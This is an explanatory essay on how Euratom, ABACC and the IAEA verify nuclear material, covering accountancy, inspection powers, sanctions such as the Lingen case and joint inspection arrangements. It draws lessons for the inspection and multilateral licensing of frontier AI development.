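# Euratom and ABACC as models for inspecting AI: regional safeguards, mutual inspection and the road to multilateral licensing

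## What do nuclear inspectors check, and why look to them for AI?

Nuclear safeguards are checks that a country is not turning nuclear material declared for peaceful use into weapons. They exist because the uranium that fuels power stations can be enriched further for use in a bomb, and reactors produce plutonium, which can also be used in one. A government's promise of peaceful use is therefore hard to trust unless outsiders can check it.

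Most of that testing falls to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body in Vienna whose statute came into force in 1957. Madden (2026), who evaluates safeguards for the agency, writes in *Viewpoint* that it now applies them in 192 states. In 2025 its staff carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, collected nearly 1,000 samples and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The agency aims for credible assurance rather than certainty, according to its glossary of safeguards terms (IAEA, 2022). It also aims to deter violations, because a government that expects early detection has less reason to attempt them.

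### Comparing the books with the stock

A plant's operator first describes its layout and how nuclear material moves through it, and the state passes this description to the IAEA. The agency uses it to divide the site into material balance areas, which are zones where all the material entering, leaving and present can be measured. For each area, the operator keeps a ledger of receipts and shipments and from time to time measures the material that is actually there. The state sends the IAEA reports based on these records.

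Inspectors then visit and compare the reports with the ledger, and the ledger with the material. They also check the accounts against the plant's operating records, such as a reactor's log of thermal power, which helps them work out how much plutonium its fuel should contain. They count and weigh items, take radiation readings from closed containers, and send small samples to a laboratory. A simple count would miss a dummy fuel assembly, and even a good measurement might not reveal that the operator had borrowed material from another plant for the inspection. Seals and cameras cover the time between visits. If inspectors sealed a reactor core last time and the seal is intact, they can leave the core closed.

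The result of all this is a subtraction:

$$\text{material unaccounted for} = (\text{opening stock} + \text{receipts} - \text{shipments}) - \text{closing stock}$$

The part in brackets is the book inventory, the amount that should be there. Suppose a plant begins the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 120 kg and ships 150 kg. Its book inventory is then 470 kg. Its staff measure the stock and find 469.2 kg, so 0.8 kg is unaccounted for.

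At a plant that handles only countable items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, the amount on the books minus the amount found should be zero, and any other result calls for an investigation into whether someone has taken material. At a plant that handles powders or liquids, a gap is normal, because every scale and assay has some error and a little material stays behind in the equipment. The gap can even be negative, as though the plant had gained plutonium.

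Inspectors compare the gap with the error they expect. The IAEA expects a standard deviation of about 0.5 per cent when the operator closes the balance at a plant that makes plutonium fuel, and about 1 per cent at a plant that extracts plutonium from spent fuel. These percentages give only the rough size of the error, because analysts combine the errors in all four terms for a real balance. Half a per cent of 470 kg is about 2.4 kg, so the missing 0.8 kg is about a third of the expected standard deviation and well within ordinary error.

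The other yardstick is 8 kg of plutonium, which the IAEA calls a "significant quantity". This is roughly the amount at which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. The figure allows for losses in processing and is not a critical mass, the minimum that sustains a chain reaction. At the fuel plant in the example, a loss of 8 kg would be more than three standard deviations and would stand out. At an extraction plant with the same stock, it would be about 1.7 standard deviations and much less clear.

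If the fuel plant held ten times as much plutonium, a measurement error of half a per cent on 4,700 kg would be 23.5 kg, almost three significant quantities, and could hide a loss of 8 kg. Because accountancy is worse at detecting a loss of a given size in a bigger plant, inspectors of large plants rely more on seals and cameras, or on near-real-time accounts that let them close the balance more often. They also add up the gaps over successive periods, because random errors tend to cancel out, whereas ten losses of 0.8 kg would add up to 8 kg.

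Time matters as well as quantity. The IAEA estimates that a state with everything else ready could turn plutonium metal into bomb components in seven to ten days, but would need one to three months if the plutonium were still in spent fuel. An annual stocktaking would come far too late in either case, so inspectors also make interim checks.

### Diversion and undeclared activity

Diversion means secretly moving declared material to a forbidden use. Under the standard agreement, it includes removal "for purposes unknown", so inspectors can report a problem without finding a weapon or a weapons programme.

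Iran shows what happens when inspectors can no longer compare a country's records with its stock of nuclear material. Before the American strikes of June 2025, the IAEA calculated that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. Nobody outside Iran has been able to establish what happened to it, according to Space War's *UN nuclear watchdog raises 'proliferation' fears over Iran sites*, an AFP report from June 2026. That stock would contain about 264 kg of uranium-235, more than ten times the 25 kg that the IAEA counts as a significant quantity in highly enriched uranium. In January 2026 the IAEA (2026) wrote to Iran that, without declarations, reports and access, it would not be able to conclude that no diversion had taken place. The letter did not accuse Iran of diversion, but inspectors could no longer tell whether any had occurred. Iran replied that the attacks and continuing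 threats had made normal safeguards legally untenable.

Undeclared activity is work at a site, or with material, that inspectors were never told about. The subtraction doesn't help find it, because there are no records to start from, and the balance at every declared plant can close while a hidden plant runs somewhere else. Inspectors have to look for traces. They found man-made uranium particles at three undeclared locations they visited in Iran in 2019 and 2020, and the IAEA spent years asking Iran to explain the particles.

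For its first decades, the agency was much better at catching diversion than at finding hidden work. Moritz von Knebel observes in *Case Study*, which examines IAEA safeguards for lessons about AI, that Iraq was in theory fully compliant by the standards of 1990. The discovery of hidden programmes pushed the agency to check whether a state's declaration was complete as well as correct, and led in 1997 to the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and access.

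### The treaty and the standard agreement

At first the IAEA checked only particular items, starting in 1959 with uranium traded between Canada and Japan. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, made the task far larger. It recognises China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States as nuclear-weapon states because they had exploded a device before 1967. Every other member undertakes not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear material. The IAEA carries out these checks but is not a party to the treaty.

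A separate agreement between the IAEA and each state, or group of states, sets out the details. Nearly all of these comprehensive safeguards agreements follow one template, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually called INFCIRC/153. It requires the state to run its own system of nuclear accounts. The agency must make full use of that system and avoid needless duplication, but it must also take independent measurements. Its technical conclusion for each material balance area gives the result of the subtraction above and the limits of accuracy.

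The template also protects the inspected state. The agency may ask only for the minimum information it needs, and must protect commercial and industrial secrets. A state can keep especially sensitive design documents on its own premises and let inspectors read them there. It can also object to an individual inspector, although repeated refusals that impede inspections go to the IAEA's Board of Governors. An AI company would probably ask for at least these protections before letting foreign inspectors into its data centre.

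Enforcement is weak. The Board can demand urgent action from a state and report non-compliance to the United Nations Security Council, but governments then decide whether to impose any serious penalty.

INFCIRC/153 binds states without nuclear weapons. The five nuclear-weapon states instead make voluntary offers, listing facilities the agency may choose to inspect. The United States and China, whose companies build most of the leading AI models, are both nuclear-weapon states, so neither has ever had to open all its peaceful nuclear work to inspection the way Japan and Brazil have.

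### Two inspectorates between the state and the world

Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, is more than a decade older than the NPT. Belgium, France, West Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands founded it by a treaty signed in 1957, and the European Commission now runs its safeguards across the European Union. Anne-Friederike Mildenstein, a legal officer at the Commission, traces its origins in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 114* (2026). The founders wanted nuclear material from the United States, then the largest supplier, which insisted that the material stay in civilian use and remain traceable. Some also saw the system as a way to keep West Germany from building a bomb. Euratom covers civil material in France, a nuclear-weapon state, as well as in its neighbours. Unlike the IAEA, it also has legal powers over the companies themselves.

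Argentina and Brazil created ABACC, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials, in July 1991 and are its only members. Based in Rio de Janeiro, it runs a common accounting system for all the nuclear material in both countries. Its inspectors audit documents, count items, take measurements and samples, and apply seals, much as inspectors from the global agency, the IAEA, do, but each country's inspectors check the other's plants. NTI, a nuclear-risk non-profit, records about 100 ABACC inspections in 2017. In December 1991 the two countries, ABACC and the IAEA signed the Quadripartite Agreement, which took effect in 1994 and brought IAEA inspectors into the same plants.

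### Licensing AI, and who might inspect it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Under a licensing rule, a developer would need permission from an authority to train or release such a model, and would have to meet stated conditions. These might require security against theft or tests for dangerous abilities, or limit compute, the processing power supplied by specialised chips in data centres. The authority could refuse a licence, or withdraw one from a developer that broke the terms. Licensing would become multilateral if many states applied the same conditions or honoured one another's licences.

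The IAEA inspects nuclear plants, but national authorities license them. The agency counts a working domestic system of licensing and enforcement among the ways a state controls its nuclear material. An AI licence would need inspection because, if it permitted a training run of a certain size, somebody would have to be able to find out how large the run was.

It is less clear how far the nuclear methods would carry over to AI. Von Knebel stresses that IAEA safeguards follow materials rather than activities, and inspectors could follow AI chips in a similar way, since chips can be counted and sealed. A data centre that a government kept off its list would be the equivalent of undeclared nuclear activity. But a trained model is a set of files, and copying it leaves the original in place, so an inventory check would not show anything missing. The nuclear record may therefore be more useful for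 deciding who should inspect AI than what they should measure.

Euratom's member states were under regional inspection before the NPT existed, and Argentina and Brazil agreed to inspect each other before they accepted comprehensive IAEA safeguards. Inspection of AI might likewise begin between neighbours or rivals, although the more obvious design is a single world agency to which states submit from the start. The two precedents began in different conditions. When Euratom's treaty took effect in January 1958, the IAEA was months old, and it did not carry out its first inspection in the field until 1962. By the time Argentina and Brazil created ABACC in 1991, the IAEA had been inspecting nuclear sites for nearly three decades. The United States and China would be starting without an established world inspectorate for AI, which puts them closer to Euratom's position than to ABACC's.

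## What can Euratom make a nuclear operator do?

The six governments that signed the Euratom treaty in March 1957 were short of energy and wanted to build nuclear industries quickly. Mildenstein, in her article for the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, describes safeguards as mainly a condition of trade. A common inspectorate let the six jointly assure the United States that its uranium would stay traceable and in civilian use.

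Fear of a West German bomb was the other motive, though that fear evidently had limits. In November 1957, eight months after the treaty, the French defence minister signed a secret nuclear agreement with his West German and Italian counterparts.

The six founding states gave up a good deal of control to get the fuel. They handed safeguards to what is now the European Commission, and Mildenstein concludes from a 1978 ruling by the European Court of Justice that safeguards no longer fall within national sovereignty. The Community also formally owns all plutonium and enriched uranium produced in or imported into the EU, although companies keep possession of it and the right to use it. This suggests that a Euratom for AI would have to offer governments something they want as much as those six wanted fuel.

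### What operators must declare

Articles 77 to 85 of the European Union's *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) set out the safeguards powers. Article 77 requires the Commission to satisfy itself that users are (1) not diverting nuclear material from the uses they have declared and (2) respecting the conditions of supply and any safeguards promises Euratom has made to other countries or international organisations. The second duty continues Euratom's original bargain with the United States. Euratom now has nuclear cooperation agreements with nine countries, including the United States, Canada and Kazakhstan.

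Under Article 78, anyone who sets up or runs a nuclear installation must declare its "basic technical characteristics" to the Commission. The UK government's *Nuclear Safeguards Bill Factsheet*, written while Britain was still in Euratom, explains that these cover the plant's operations and how the operator accounts for its nuclear material.

A reprocessing plant, which chemically extracts plutonium from spent fuel, also needs the Commission's approval for its technique. As worded, this requirement covers only the chemical technique, and only as far as safeguards require, while national authorities still license the plant. Mildenstein reads it more broadly, as a power to authorise operators, which the IAEA does not have. The requirement is the closest Euratom's safeguards come to a licence, because no other provision in the chapter makes an operator get the inspectorate's consent to the way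 it works.

Article 79 obliges operators to keep records of the material they use, produce or transport. Operators report directly to the Commission and tell their own government what they have sent. This means a government cannot delay or alter the reports on the way, as it in principle could in the IAEA's standard system, where the state sends them.

It also leaves some governments with little to do. As Södersten (2019) points out in *The Changing Landscape of Non-proliferation and the EU*, EU law does not require a country to have a national safeguards authority. Germany and Spain have no separate one, while Finland and Sweden kept theirs. She considers this less than ideal because conditions for operators may differ between countries.

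The definition of waste shows how much the Commission decides for itself. Under the EU's rules on radioactive waste, each member state has a say in what counts as waste. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision approving a Commission Regulation (Euratom)* (2023) explains that for safeguards, the Commission is the regulator, and its definition must consider whether anyone could practically or economically recover the nuclear material. A looser definition might let an operator write off plutonium that somebody could later extract.

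Under Article 80, the Commission can also require an operator to deposit recovered plutonium in a supervised store if the operator is neither using it nor ready to use it. The store must return the plutonium as soon as the operator asks for it.

### Access at all times

Before an inspector's first assignment in a country, the Commission consults that country's government. This consultation covers all the inspector's later visits, and the treaty gives the government no veto. After showing proof of authority, the inspector has access "at all times" to places, data and the people who work with nuclear material, to the extent that safeguards require. The government may send its own officials along, but they must not delay the inspector. The inspectors are the Commission's own staff, whereas ABACC assigns inspectors to plants by nationality.

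If someone opposes an inspection, the Commission must apply to the President of the Court of Justice for an order, and the President has three days to decide. If delay would be dangerous, the Commission can issue a written order itself and submit it to the President for approval afterwards. Either way, the national authorities must then make sure the inspectors get in. The Commission cannot force entry itself, so it depends on governments to obey the Court.

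The IAEA has nothing like this three-day procedure. No standing court can settle a dispute between the agency and a state over a safeguards agreement. The agreements provide for arbitration panels, but nobody has ever brought a case to one.

Because the treaty does not mention advance notice, inspectors may arrive with or without it. In practice they announce most visits so that operators can plan around them. The Commission reasons that diverting material is technically difficult anyway at many installations, such as power reactors. In its report for 2020 and 2021, it counted 82 inspections in 2020 that were unannounced or came at 48 hours' notice or less, and 62 in 2021. The IAEA requested some of these and took part in them. Britain's departure from Euratom safeguards after 2020 may explain part of the fall, since Britain has large nuclear sites such as Sellafield.

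### Action against states and companies

Inspectors report any infringement to the Commission, which can then pursue the state, the company or both. Under Article 82 it can set a government a deadline for ending the infringement. If the government misses the deadline, the Commission or any member state concerned can go straight to the Court. Ordinary EU law first requires a formal exchange in which the accused state answers the allegations. Mildenstein reads the shortcut as a sign that the founders expected such cases to be urgent.

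These powers last only as long as a country's membership. The United Kingdom left Euratom when it left the EU in January 2020, and transitional arrangements ended at the end of that year. Södersten had expected the withdrawal to scale down safeguards in Britain, and thought its most serious consequences would be for non-proliferation.

Article 83 deals with companies and individuals. It gives the Commission four sanctions, in order of severity:

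1. a warning;
2. the withdrawal of special benefits, such as financial or technical assistance;
3. up to four months under an outside administrator, whom the Commission and the national government choose together;
4. the removal of some or all of the company's nuclear material.

The last of these could shut down a company's plant, because the plant could not run without the material. *Nuclear safeguards in the European Atomic Energy Community (EURATOM)* (Kilb, 2015) compares the Commission's powers over operators and states with those it has in EU competition law. The powers are similar, but competition law also lets the Commission fine companies, and none of the four sanctions is a fine. Companies can challenge a sanction in court, and an appeal suspends it unless the Court orders otherwise.

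### A forgotten pallet at Lingen

The Commission has put an operator under administration only once. The operator was Advanced Nuclear Fuels, which made reactor fuel at Lingen in north-west Germany. It received uranium from its American parent company in Richland, Washington, and sent the empty containers back.

The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 1 August 1990* describes how, on 8 May 1990, staff moved a pallet carrying two containers to take out one of the four boxes of uranium inside. Afterwards someone put the pallet outdoors, near the store for empty containers, and forgot about it. The other three boxes, which together weighed about 147 kg, were still in the containers.

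Three days later another employee was loading 72 empty containers for Richland. He saw labels warning of radioactive material on the pallet's containers, but assumed from where the containers stood that they were empty, and replaced the warnings with labels for empty containers. An ordinary haulier drove the load to Luxembourg airport. The containers flew to Seattle on 12 May and reached Richland by road on 15 May. A routine radiation check there revealed the uranium. The seals showed that nobody had removed any of it. Staff at Lingen learned of the loss from the Americans, and the company told the Commission the next day.

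The three boxes held roughly 5 kg of uranium-235, a small amount compared with the 75 kg in the IAEA's significant quantity for low-enriched uranium. The Commission nevertheless treated the case as serious, partly because someone could easily have enriched the uranium further. The company had not recorded the change in its stock, kept correct operating records or given the Commission advance notice of an export. That notice was due eight working days before the shipment was prepared.

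The Commission accepted that nobody had intended a diversion. The plant's annual stocktaking had found a difference of only about 0.1 per cent between the books and the stock. But the Commission was troubled by a series of careless acts, with no second check to catch them, at a plant that constantly shipped containers. It ruled out a warning as too mild and imposed four months of administration, the maximum.

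The administrators' job covered only safeguards, but for that purpose they could enter every office, read every document and give instructions to managers and staff. Their task was to check the company's internal rules, rewrite them where necessary and supervise how staff applied them. They began on 21 August 1990.

The company went to court in October. It argued that the Commission could have sent inspectors instead, and that it had already introduced safeguards, including a radiation check whenever staff loaded empty containers. It had also received more than 350 consignments since 1979 without making such a mistake when it returned the containers. Because the appeal suspended the sanction, the Commission asked for immediate enforcement. In *Advanced Nuclear Fuels GmbH v Commission of the European Communities* (1990), the European Court of Justice ordered immediate enforcement on 7 December,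 two weeks before the four months were due to end. The judges pointed out that the company had not noticed the missing uranium until outsiders told it, and took into account that it was willing to accept the administration for its full term.

In January 1993 the Court upheld the sanction. Mildenstein reads the judgment to mean that the Commission may act against past infringements as well as continuing ones, so a company cannot escape a penalty by correcting the infringement before the Commission decides.

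The case shows that the Commission can put people inside a company to change how it works, even when no one has diverted nuclear material. It also shows that sanctions can take longer to enforce than inspections. The Court must rule on a blocked inspection within three days, but the administration did not regain legal force until two months after the company appealed. A company that resisted might have kept the administrators out for much of that time.

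### Seven warnings

Mildenstein lists seven other sanction decisions, all of them warnings. The first came in 1992 and the last in 2006.

| Year | Operator | Country |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | UKAEA Dounreay | United Kingdom |
| 1994 | Escuela Tecnica Superior | Spain |
| 1994 | ATUE Cadarache | France |
| 1996 | Jenson Tungsten | United Kingdom |
| 1997 | Enusa Juzbado | Spain |
| 2005 | UKAEA Harwell | United Kingdom |
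| 2006 | BNG Sellafield | United Kingdom |

The Commission published five of the seven decisions and kept the other two, on Cadarache and Harwell, private. It has never used its powers to withdraw benefits or take away material. The list alone doesn't show whether operators behaved well enough to make these harsher measures unnecessary or the Commission was reluctant to use them.

Nobody has detected a major diversion since the Euratom treaty took effect in 1958. Kilb, who worked for Euratom, attributes this to the combination of inspections, court action and sanctions. That probably gives them too much credit, because the record would look the same if no operator or government had wanted to cheat. Euratom's record is better evidence that companies and governments will tolerate such intrusive powers for decades.

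### France and the defence exemption

Article 84 forbids the Commission from discriminating based on the intended use of nuclear material. French civil plants are therefore subject to the same rules as Belgian or German ones, even though France has nuclear weapons.

The same article exempts material for defence while it is being specially processed for that purpose and once it is in a military establishment under an operational plan. The exemption covers other military uses as well as weapons. According to EU Monitor's *Regulation 2005/302*, the detailed rules in force until 2025 also excluded whole installations that France or the United Kingdom had assigned to defence. In member states without nuclear weapons, all nuclear material stays under Euratom safeguards.

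Euratom checks whether users keep to the purpose they have declared, not whether a country is making bombs. France can take material out of the civil system for its weapons without diverting anything in the Euratom treaty's sense. For this reason, Mildenstein does not regard the treaty as a classical non-proliferation instrument.

France is the nearest precedent here for an AI agreement, which might ask the United States and China to open civil work to inspectors while keeping military work closed. The boundary would be harder to draw for AI. Material for a weapon goes through special processing and ends up at a military site, so it physically leaves the civil system at some point. A data centre could switch from a commercial job to a military one without anything leaving the building. A defence exemption for AI would need some other dividing line, or it could become a way to avoid inspection.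 This comparison is an inference from the nuclear rules, which were not written for computers.

### New rules and an AI reviewer

The treaty's safeguards articles leave the details of record-keeping to a regulation made by the European Commission and approved by the Council, which represents the member governments. The first dates from 1959. The current one, Regulation 2025/974, took effect on 6 July 2025 and replaced rules from 2005. The Commission had found in a 2022 evaluation that the old regulation still worked but was gradually becoming less effective as technology and the nuclear industry changed.

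Operators of complex installations must now provide design information earlier, when they plan to build, significantly modify or dismantle a plant. Inspectors can then ask for room for cameras and seals while changes are still cheap, which the industry calls safeguards by design. The European Commission (2025) also lists new templates for describing underground waste repositories and novel reactors, more electronic reporting, and lighter duties for users of small amounts of material.

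The new rules came about three years after the evaluation and replaced a regulation that had been in force for two decades. That pace may suit an industry that takes years to build a plant, but rules for AI inspectors would go out of date much sooner. A treaty on AI should therefore, like Euratom, keep the technical detail out of the treaty itself, and revise that detail far more often.

Inspectors have begun to use AI themselves. In Luxembourg, they must review thousands of hours of surveillance footage from nuclear plants. According to the Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026), a new tool can pick out periods when something relevant may have happened. In one comparison, it cut the number of events that people had to review closely from 700 in six months to 11. Inspectors trained the models and still decide what the footage shows. Euratom is now introducing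 the tool across the EU.

The centre, which is the Commission's own research service and built the tool, reports that the tool still catches everything that matters, but it gives no rate of missed events. An inspectorate needs that figure most, because the harm of missing one removal of plutonium would outweigh the benefit of having 689 fewer events to review.

### What the inspectors do not look for

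Euratom's powers work best on plants that operators have declared. Its inspectors look for errors in the accounts, differences between a plant and its declared design, and signs of diversion. According to Mildenstein, they do not routinely use methods for finding undeclared activity, such as testing the surroundings for traces of radioactive material. She relies on a 1997 study, so inspectors may now do more than she describes.

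The treaty directs inspectors to declared work, because Article 77 requires the Commission to check material against the uses its owners have declared. The Commission could still impose sanctions on someone who built a secret enrichment plant, since failing to declare it would break Article 78.

Within the EU, the search for hidden nuclear plants falls mainly to the IAEA, under the Additional Protocol. Euratom has one advantage, however, because its accounts begin with uranium ore, whereas IAEA safeguards under the NPT start only after processing. Anyone supplying a hidden plant from a European mine would have to falsify the records from the ore stage onwards or find ore that was never recorded. For AI, the equivalent would be to start accounting at the chip factory instead of the data centre.

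## How do Euratom and the IAEA inspect the same plants?

Euratom's inspectors were at work by the end of 1960, before the IAEA had carried out any field inspections. In 1958 the United States was preparing to supply Euratom with nuclear fuel and technology, and agreed to let Euratom check its own members instead of sending American inspectors. The IAEA's first director general, the American Sterling Cole, tried to stop this arrangement, but the United States went ahead with it. He objected that it was self-inspection, and thought it undermined the main purpose of his agency and would lead other regions to demand the same privilege, perhaps through a "Latinatom".

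Euratom's inspectors worked for the Community, not for the government whose plants they visited, so the term "self-inspection" was not quite accurate. But Euratom's six members shared an interest in nuclear trade, and countries outside the group had to rely on its assurance that no member was cheating.

### A compromise in Geneva

The dispute returned in the mid-1960s, when American and Soviet diplomats were negotiating the NPT. Bunn (2006), a member of the American delegation, recalls in *Brief History of NPT Safeguards Article* that the Soviet Union insisted on IAEA inspection in every Euratom country except France, which it accepted as a nuclear-weapon state. West Germany and Italy objected to IAEA inspectors, some of whom could be Soviet citizens. An article in the IAEA's bulletin adds that the Soviet Union was willing to have the agency inspect its own allies if it inspected West Germany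 too.

British diplomats heard other worries in the capitals of the six. Officials feared that the IAEA would absorb Euratom's powers and that its inspectors would spy for commercial rivals, according to the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute that publishes Cold War documents. Japan and the Euratom members without nuclear weapons resented a treaty that would open their civil plants to inspection but not those of the nuclear-weapon states. According to the US State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, America's voluntary agreement with the IAEA, signed in 1977, grew out of these negotiations.

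The Americans first tried a vague draft, in August 1965, which called for IAEA "or equivalent international safeguards". The deputy director of the US arms control agency suggested treating Euratom's inspectors like a company's own bookkeepers and the IAEA's like outside accountants who check the books from time to time. Euratom's members could not agree on that, so the next American draft, in 1966, left out inspection altogether.

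Roland Timerbaev, a Soviet diplomat whom Bunn had got to know on walks in the mountains near Geneva, broke the deadlock by proposing wording that let states accept IAEA safeguards "either individually or together with other states". Neither delegation had permission to change its position, so each told its own government that the joint draft had come from the other side.

Timerbaev's phrase remains in Article III.4 of the NPT, which lets Euratom's members negotiate with the IAEA as a group, though it doesn't name Euratom. The five members without nuclear weapons signed the treaty but delayed ratifying it until they had terms they could accept. Bunn points out that this gave them leverage over both their own agreement and INFCIRC/153, the template for all such agreements. Talks on their own agreement began in November 1971 and took seven rounds. The parties signed it in April 1973, and it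 took effect in 1977, nine years after the NPT opened for signature.

### What the 1973 agreement requires

The agreement (IAEA document INFCIRC/193) binds the IAEA, Euratom and Euratom's members without nuclear weapons. Its text, the Centre for International Law's *1973 Agreement Between Belgium, Denmark, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands* (1973), sets the IAEA two duties that are hard to reconcile. The agency must verify Euratom's findings, partly through "independent measurements and observations". It must also take "due account of the effectiveness" of Euratom's own system, and all the parties must avoid unnecessary duplication. Repeating all of Euratom's work would waste most of the effort, but Cole's objection would stand if the IAEA simply accepted Euratom's findings.

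An attached Protocol sets out how the two inspectorates share the work. Information reaches the IAEA in five steps:

1. The Commission collects a description of the plant from the operator, using a questionnaire that it has agreed with the IAEA. The two bodies examine the design together, and the IAEA then checks it at the plant in cooperation with the Commission.
2. The Commission proposes inspection methods and estimates the effort they will take. Together the two bodies write a "facility attachment", a confidential document that sets the procedures and the number of inspection days for that plant.
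3. The operator sends its accounts to the Commission, which checks them and keeps central accounts.
4. The Commission reports changes in stock to the IAEA every month. After a stocktaking, it also sends a list of the material found and the resulting balance.
5. After an inspection that IAEA staff attended, the Commission hands over its working papers. For its other inspections under the agreement, it sends a report.

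All the routine accounts therefore pass through the Commission. If the Commission passed on a false figure, the IAEA would have to detect the error using other evidence, mainly from the plant.

The Protocol gives Euratom the leading role there too. The Commission plans the inspections in cooperation with the IAEA, whose staff attend some of them. IAEA inspectors must work by observing Euratom's inspectors whenever that is enough to achieve their purpose. They may carry out their own unplanned checks only if these are essential and urgent, the need could not have been foreseen, and the IAEA could not otherwise do its job.

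The IAEA's reduced workload depends on Euratom continuing to do its share. The number of IAEA inspection days in each facility attachment is normally a maximum, provided that the Commission keeps sending its reports and puts in the inspection effort it promised for that plant. If the IAEA believes that the Commission has broken a condition, a Liaison Committee of the two bodies meets as soon as possible and may propose new limits.

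### A thin layer of samples

Fischer, in *IAEA/EURATOM Agreement*, explained the technical reasoning for the IAEA in 1973. Euratom takes samples to check the operator's figures, and the IAEA takes duplicates of some of those samples. This adds a "thin" layer of sampling to Euratom's "fatter" one and lets the IAEA test the operator's measurements and Euratom's at the same time.

Suppose that Euratom takes 100 samples and reports false results for 10 of them, each far enough out for a second measurement to expose it. The IAEA picks 20 of the 100 at random and measures duplicates. The chance that it misses all 10 is the number of ways to pick 20 from the 90 honest samples, divided by the number of ways to pick 20 from all 100:

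$$P(\text{miss}) = \binom{90}{20} \Big/ \binom{100}{20} \approx 0.095$$

With a fifth of the work, the IAEA would have about a 90 per cent chance of catching at least one false result if many were false, but only a 20 per cent chance if just one were.

Fischer attaches the conditions that the IAEA must be able to verify both the operator's measurements and Euratom's, and that the samples must be purely random. If Euratom knew in advance which 20 samples the IAEA would choose, it could falsify the others without risk. The Protocol therefore requires the two bodies to agree beforehand on how to select samples at random.

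Random selection only covers items that the operator has declared. Before an inspection, the Commission uses the operator's information to tell the IAEA how many items there are to inspect and what they are. A container missing from that list cannot be sampled, so inspectors would have to notice it in the plant or find a discrepancy in the accounts. The same would presumably apply to AI. A second inspectorate could recheck a random sample of another's records of training runs, but this would not reveal a run that nobody had recorded.

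INFCIRC/153 lets the IAEA reduce its routine inspections where a country's control system is independent of the plant operators. Fischer took this to mean that the IAEA must consider how far Euratom could check operators' accounts impartially. The Commission's direct authority over companies and its use of its own staff as inspectors therefore also help it win concessions from the IAEA.

### From watching to sharing the work

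The two inspectorates began with two working methods. At plants that handled natural, depleted or low-enriched uranium, they used "observation", in which IAEA inspectors watched Euratom inspectors work. At enrichment plants, and at plants holding plutonium or highly enriched uranium that had not been in a reactor, they formed "joint teams" and inspected together.

Neither method saved much labour. Mildenstein notes in an article for the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency that under the observation method, the IAEA sent as many inspectors as Euratom to follow everything they did. Joint teams were meant to prevent duplication but led the two bodies to duplicate routine work systematically.

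Thorstensen and Chitumbo, IAEA officials responsible for these inspections, reviewed the problem in 1995 in *Safeguards in the European Union*. In 1990 the IAEA took more than 300 samples for analysis in Euratom countries, and Thorstensen and Chitumbo assume Euratom took at least as many. Each body had its own laboratory, and about half of the samples would have been enough. The two bodies were also developing separate video surveillance systems.

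This also left the IAEA with fewer resources for inspections in the rest of the world. *The role of regional systems in international non-proliferation safeguards*, a European Commission paper, estimates that in 1990 the IAEA spent about 80 per cent of its safeguards resources where diversion was unlikely or out of the question, and attributes this to the political principle of treating all states alike. The Commission had an interest in arguing this, since lighter IAEA inspection would suit it. But the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme in 1991 made it harder to defend spending so much time on the declared plants of Western Europe.

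On 28 April 1992 Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, and the European commissioner for energy agreed to replace both methods with the New Partnership Approach. Its central rule is "one job, one person": one inspector carries out a task for both bodies. Euratom and the IAEA also share laboratories and training, and use equipment in place of inspectors where they can.

The new scheme provided for one full check of the stock each year at an ordinary power reactor, plus three shorter visits at quarterly intervals, which a single inspector from either body could make. At one plant making mixed-oxide fuel, which combines plutonium and uranium, equipment was to replace the continuous presence of inspectors, who would instead visit for four or five days a month.

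Thorstensen and Chitumbo measure the savings in person-days of IAEA inspection:

| Plant | Before, per year | After, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Low-enriched uranium fuel plant, Germany | 450 | 65 |
| First mixed-oxide fuel plant | 650 | 330 |
| Second mixed-oxide fuel plant | 410 | 290 |
| All plants under the 1973 agreement | about 3,000 | about 1,200 |

The IAEA expected to reach 150 days at the second mixed-oxide plant once all the equipment was in place. The largest cut in the table, by far, was at the German plant, whose uranium would have needed much more enrichment for use in a bomb.

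The partnership accounts for only part of the fall from 3,000 to 1,200. Two large plants closed in the same period, and Thorstensen and Chitumbo give no separate figure for the effect. The first mixed-oxide plant was also not fully operating. The figures measure inspection effort, not whether inspectors were still as likely to detect a diversion. The IAEA said that it still met all its technical criteria and that much of the earlier effort had gone beyond them. It used part of the effort it saved to inspect the newly independent states of the former Soviet Union.

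### Can a shared inspection be independent?

"One job, one person" makes the old objection harder to answer. If a Euratom inspector weighs a container alone, the IAEA has to rely on that inspector's account, whereas an IAEA inspector who watched the weighing would at least have seen the scale.

Blix told the IAEA's Board of Governors in June 1992 that he would not accept arrangements "tantamount to a delegation of our safeguards tasks". The IAEA had to have all the information it needed and draw its own conclusions, and its officials offered several ways to ensure this.

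The oldest was the agency's own access to samples, which it could still analyse itself. The partnership added quality controls on work that one inspector did for both bodies. It also let each body decide which activities it needed for its own conclusion, so the IAEA could insist on another check if it was not satisfied. This right matters even if the agency seldom uses it, because a Euratom inspector can't rule out that the IAEA will repeat a measurement.

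Shared instruments need different protection because a Euratom inspector may install or remove a camera that the IAEA also relies on. The cameras came in sealed units that would reveal tampering, and the IAEA and Euratom fitted devices that recorded where each unit had been. Staff of both bodies then reviewed the results together in Luxembourg.

These measures protect the IAEA reasonably well against one careless or dishonest Euratom inspector, but less well against a fault in a shared method, because both bodies would make the same mistake and comparing their findings would not reveal it. For example, if both came to rely on the same AI tool to sort surveillance footage, they would both miss whatever it missed.

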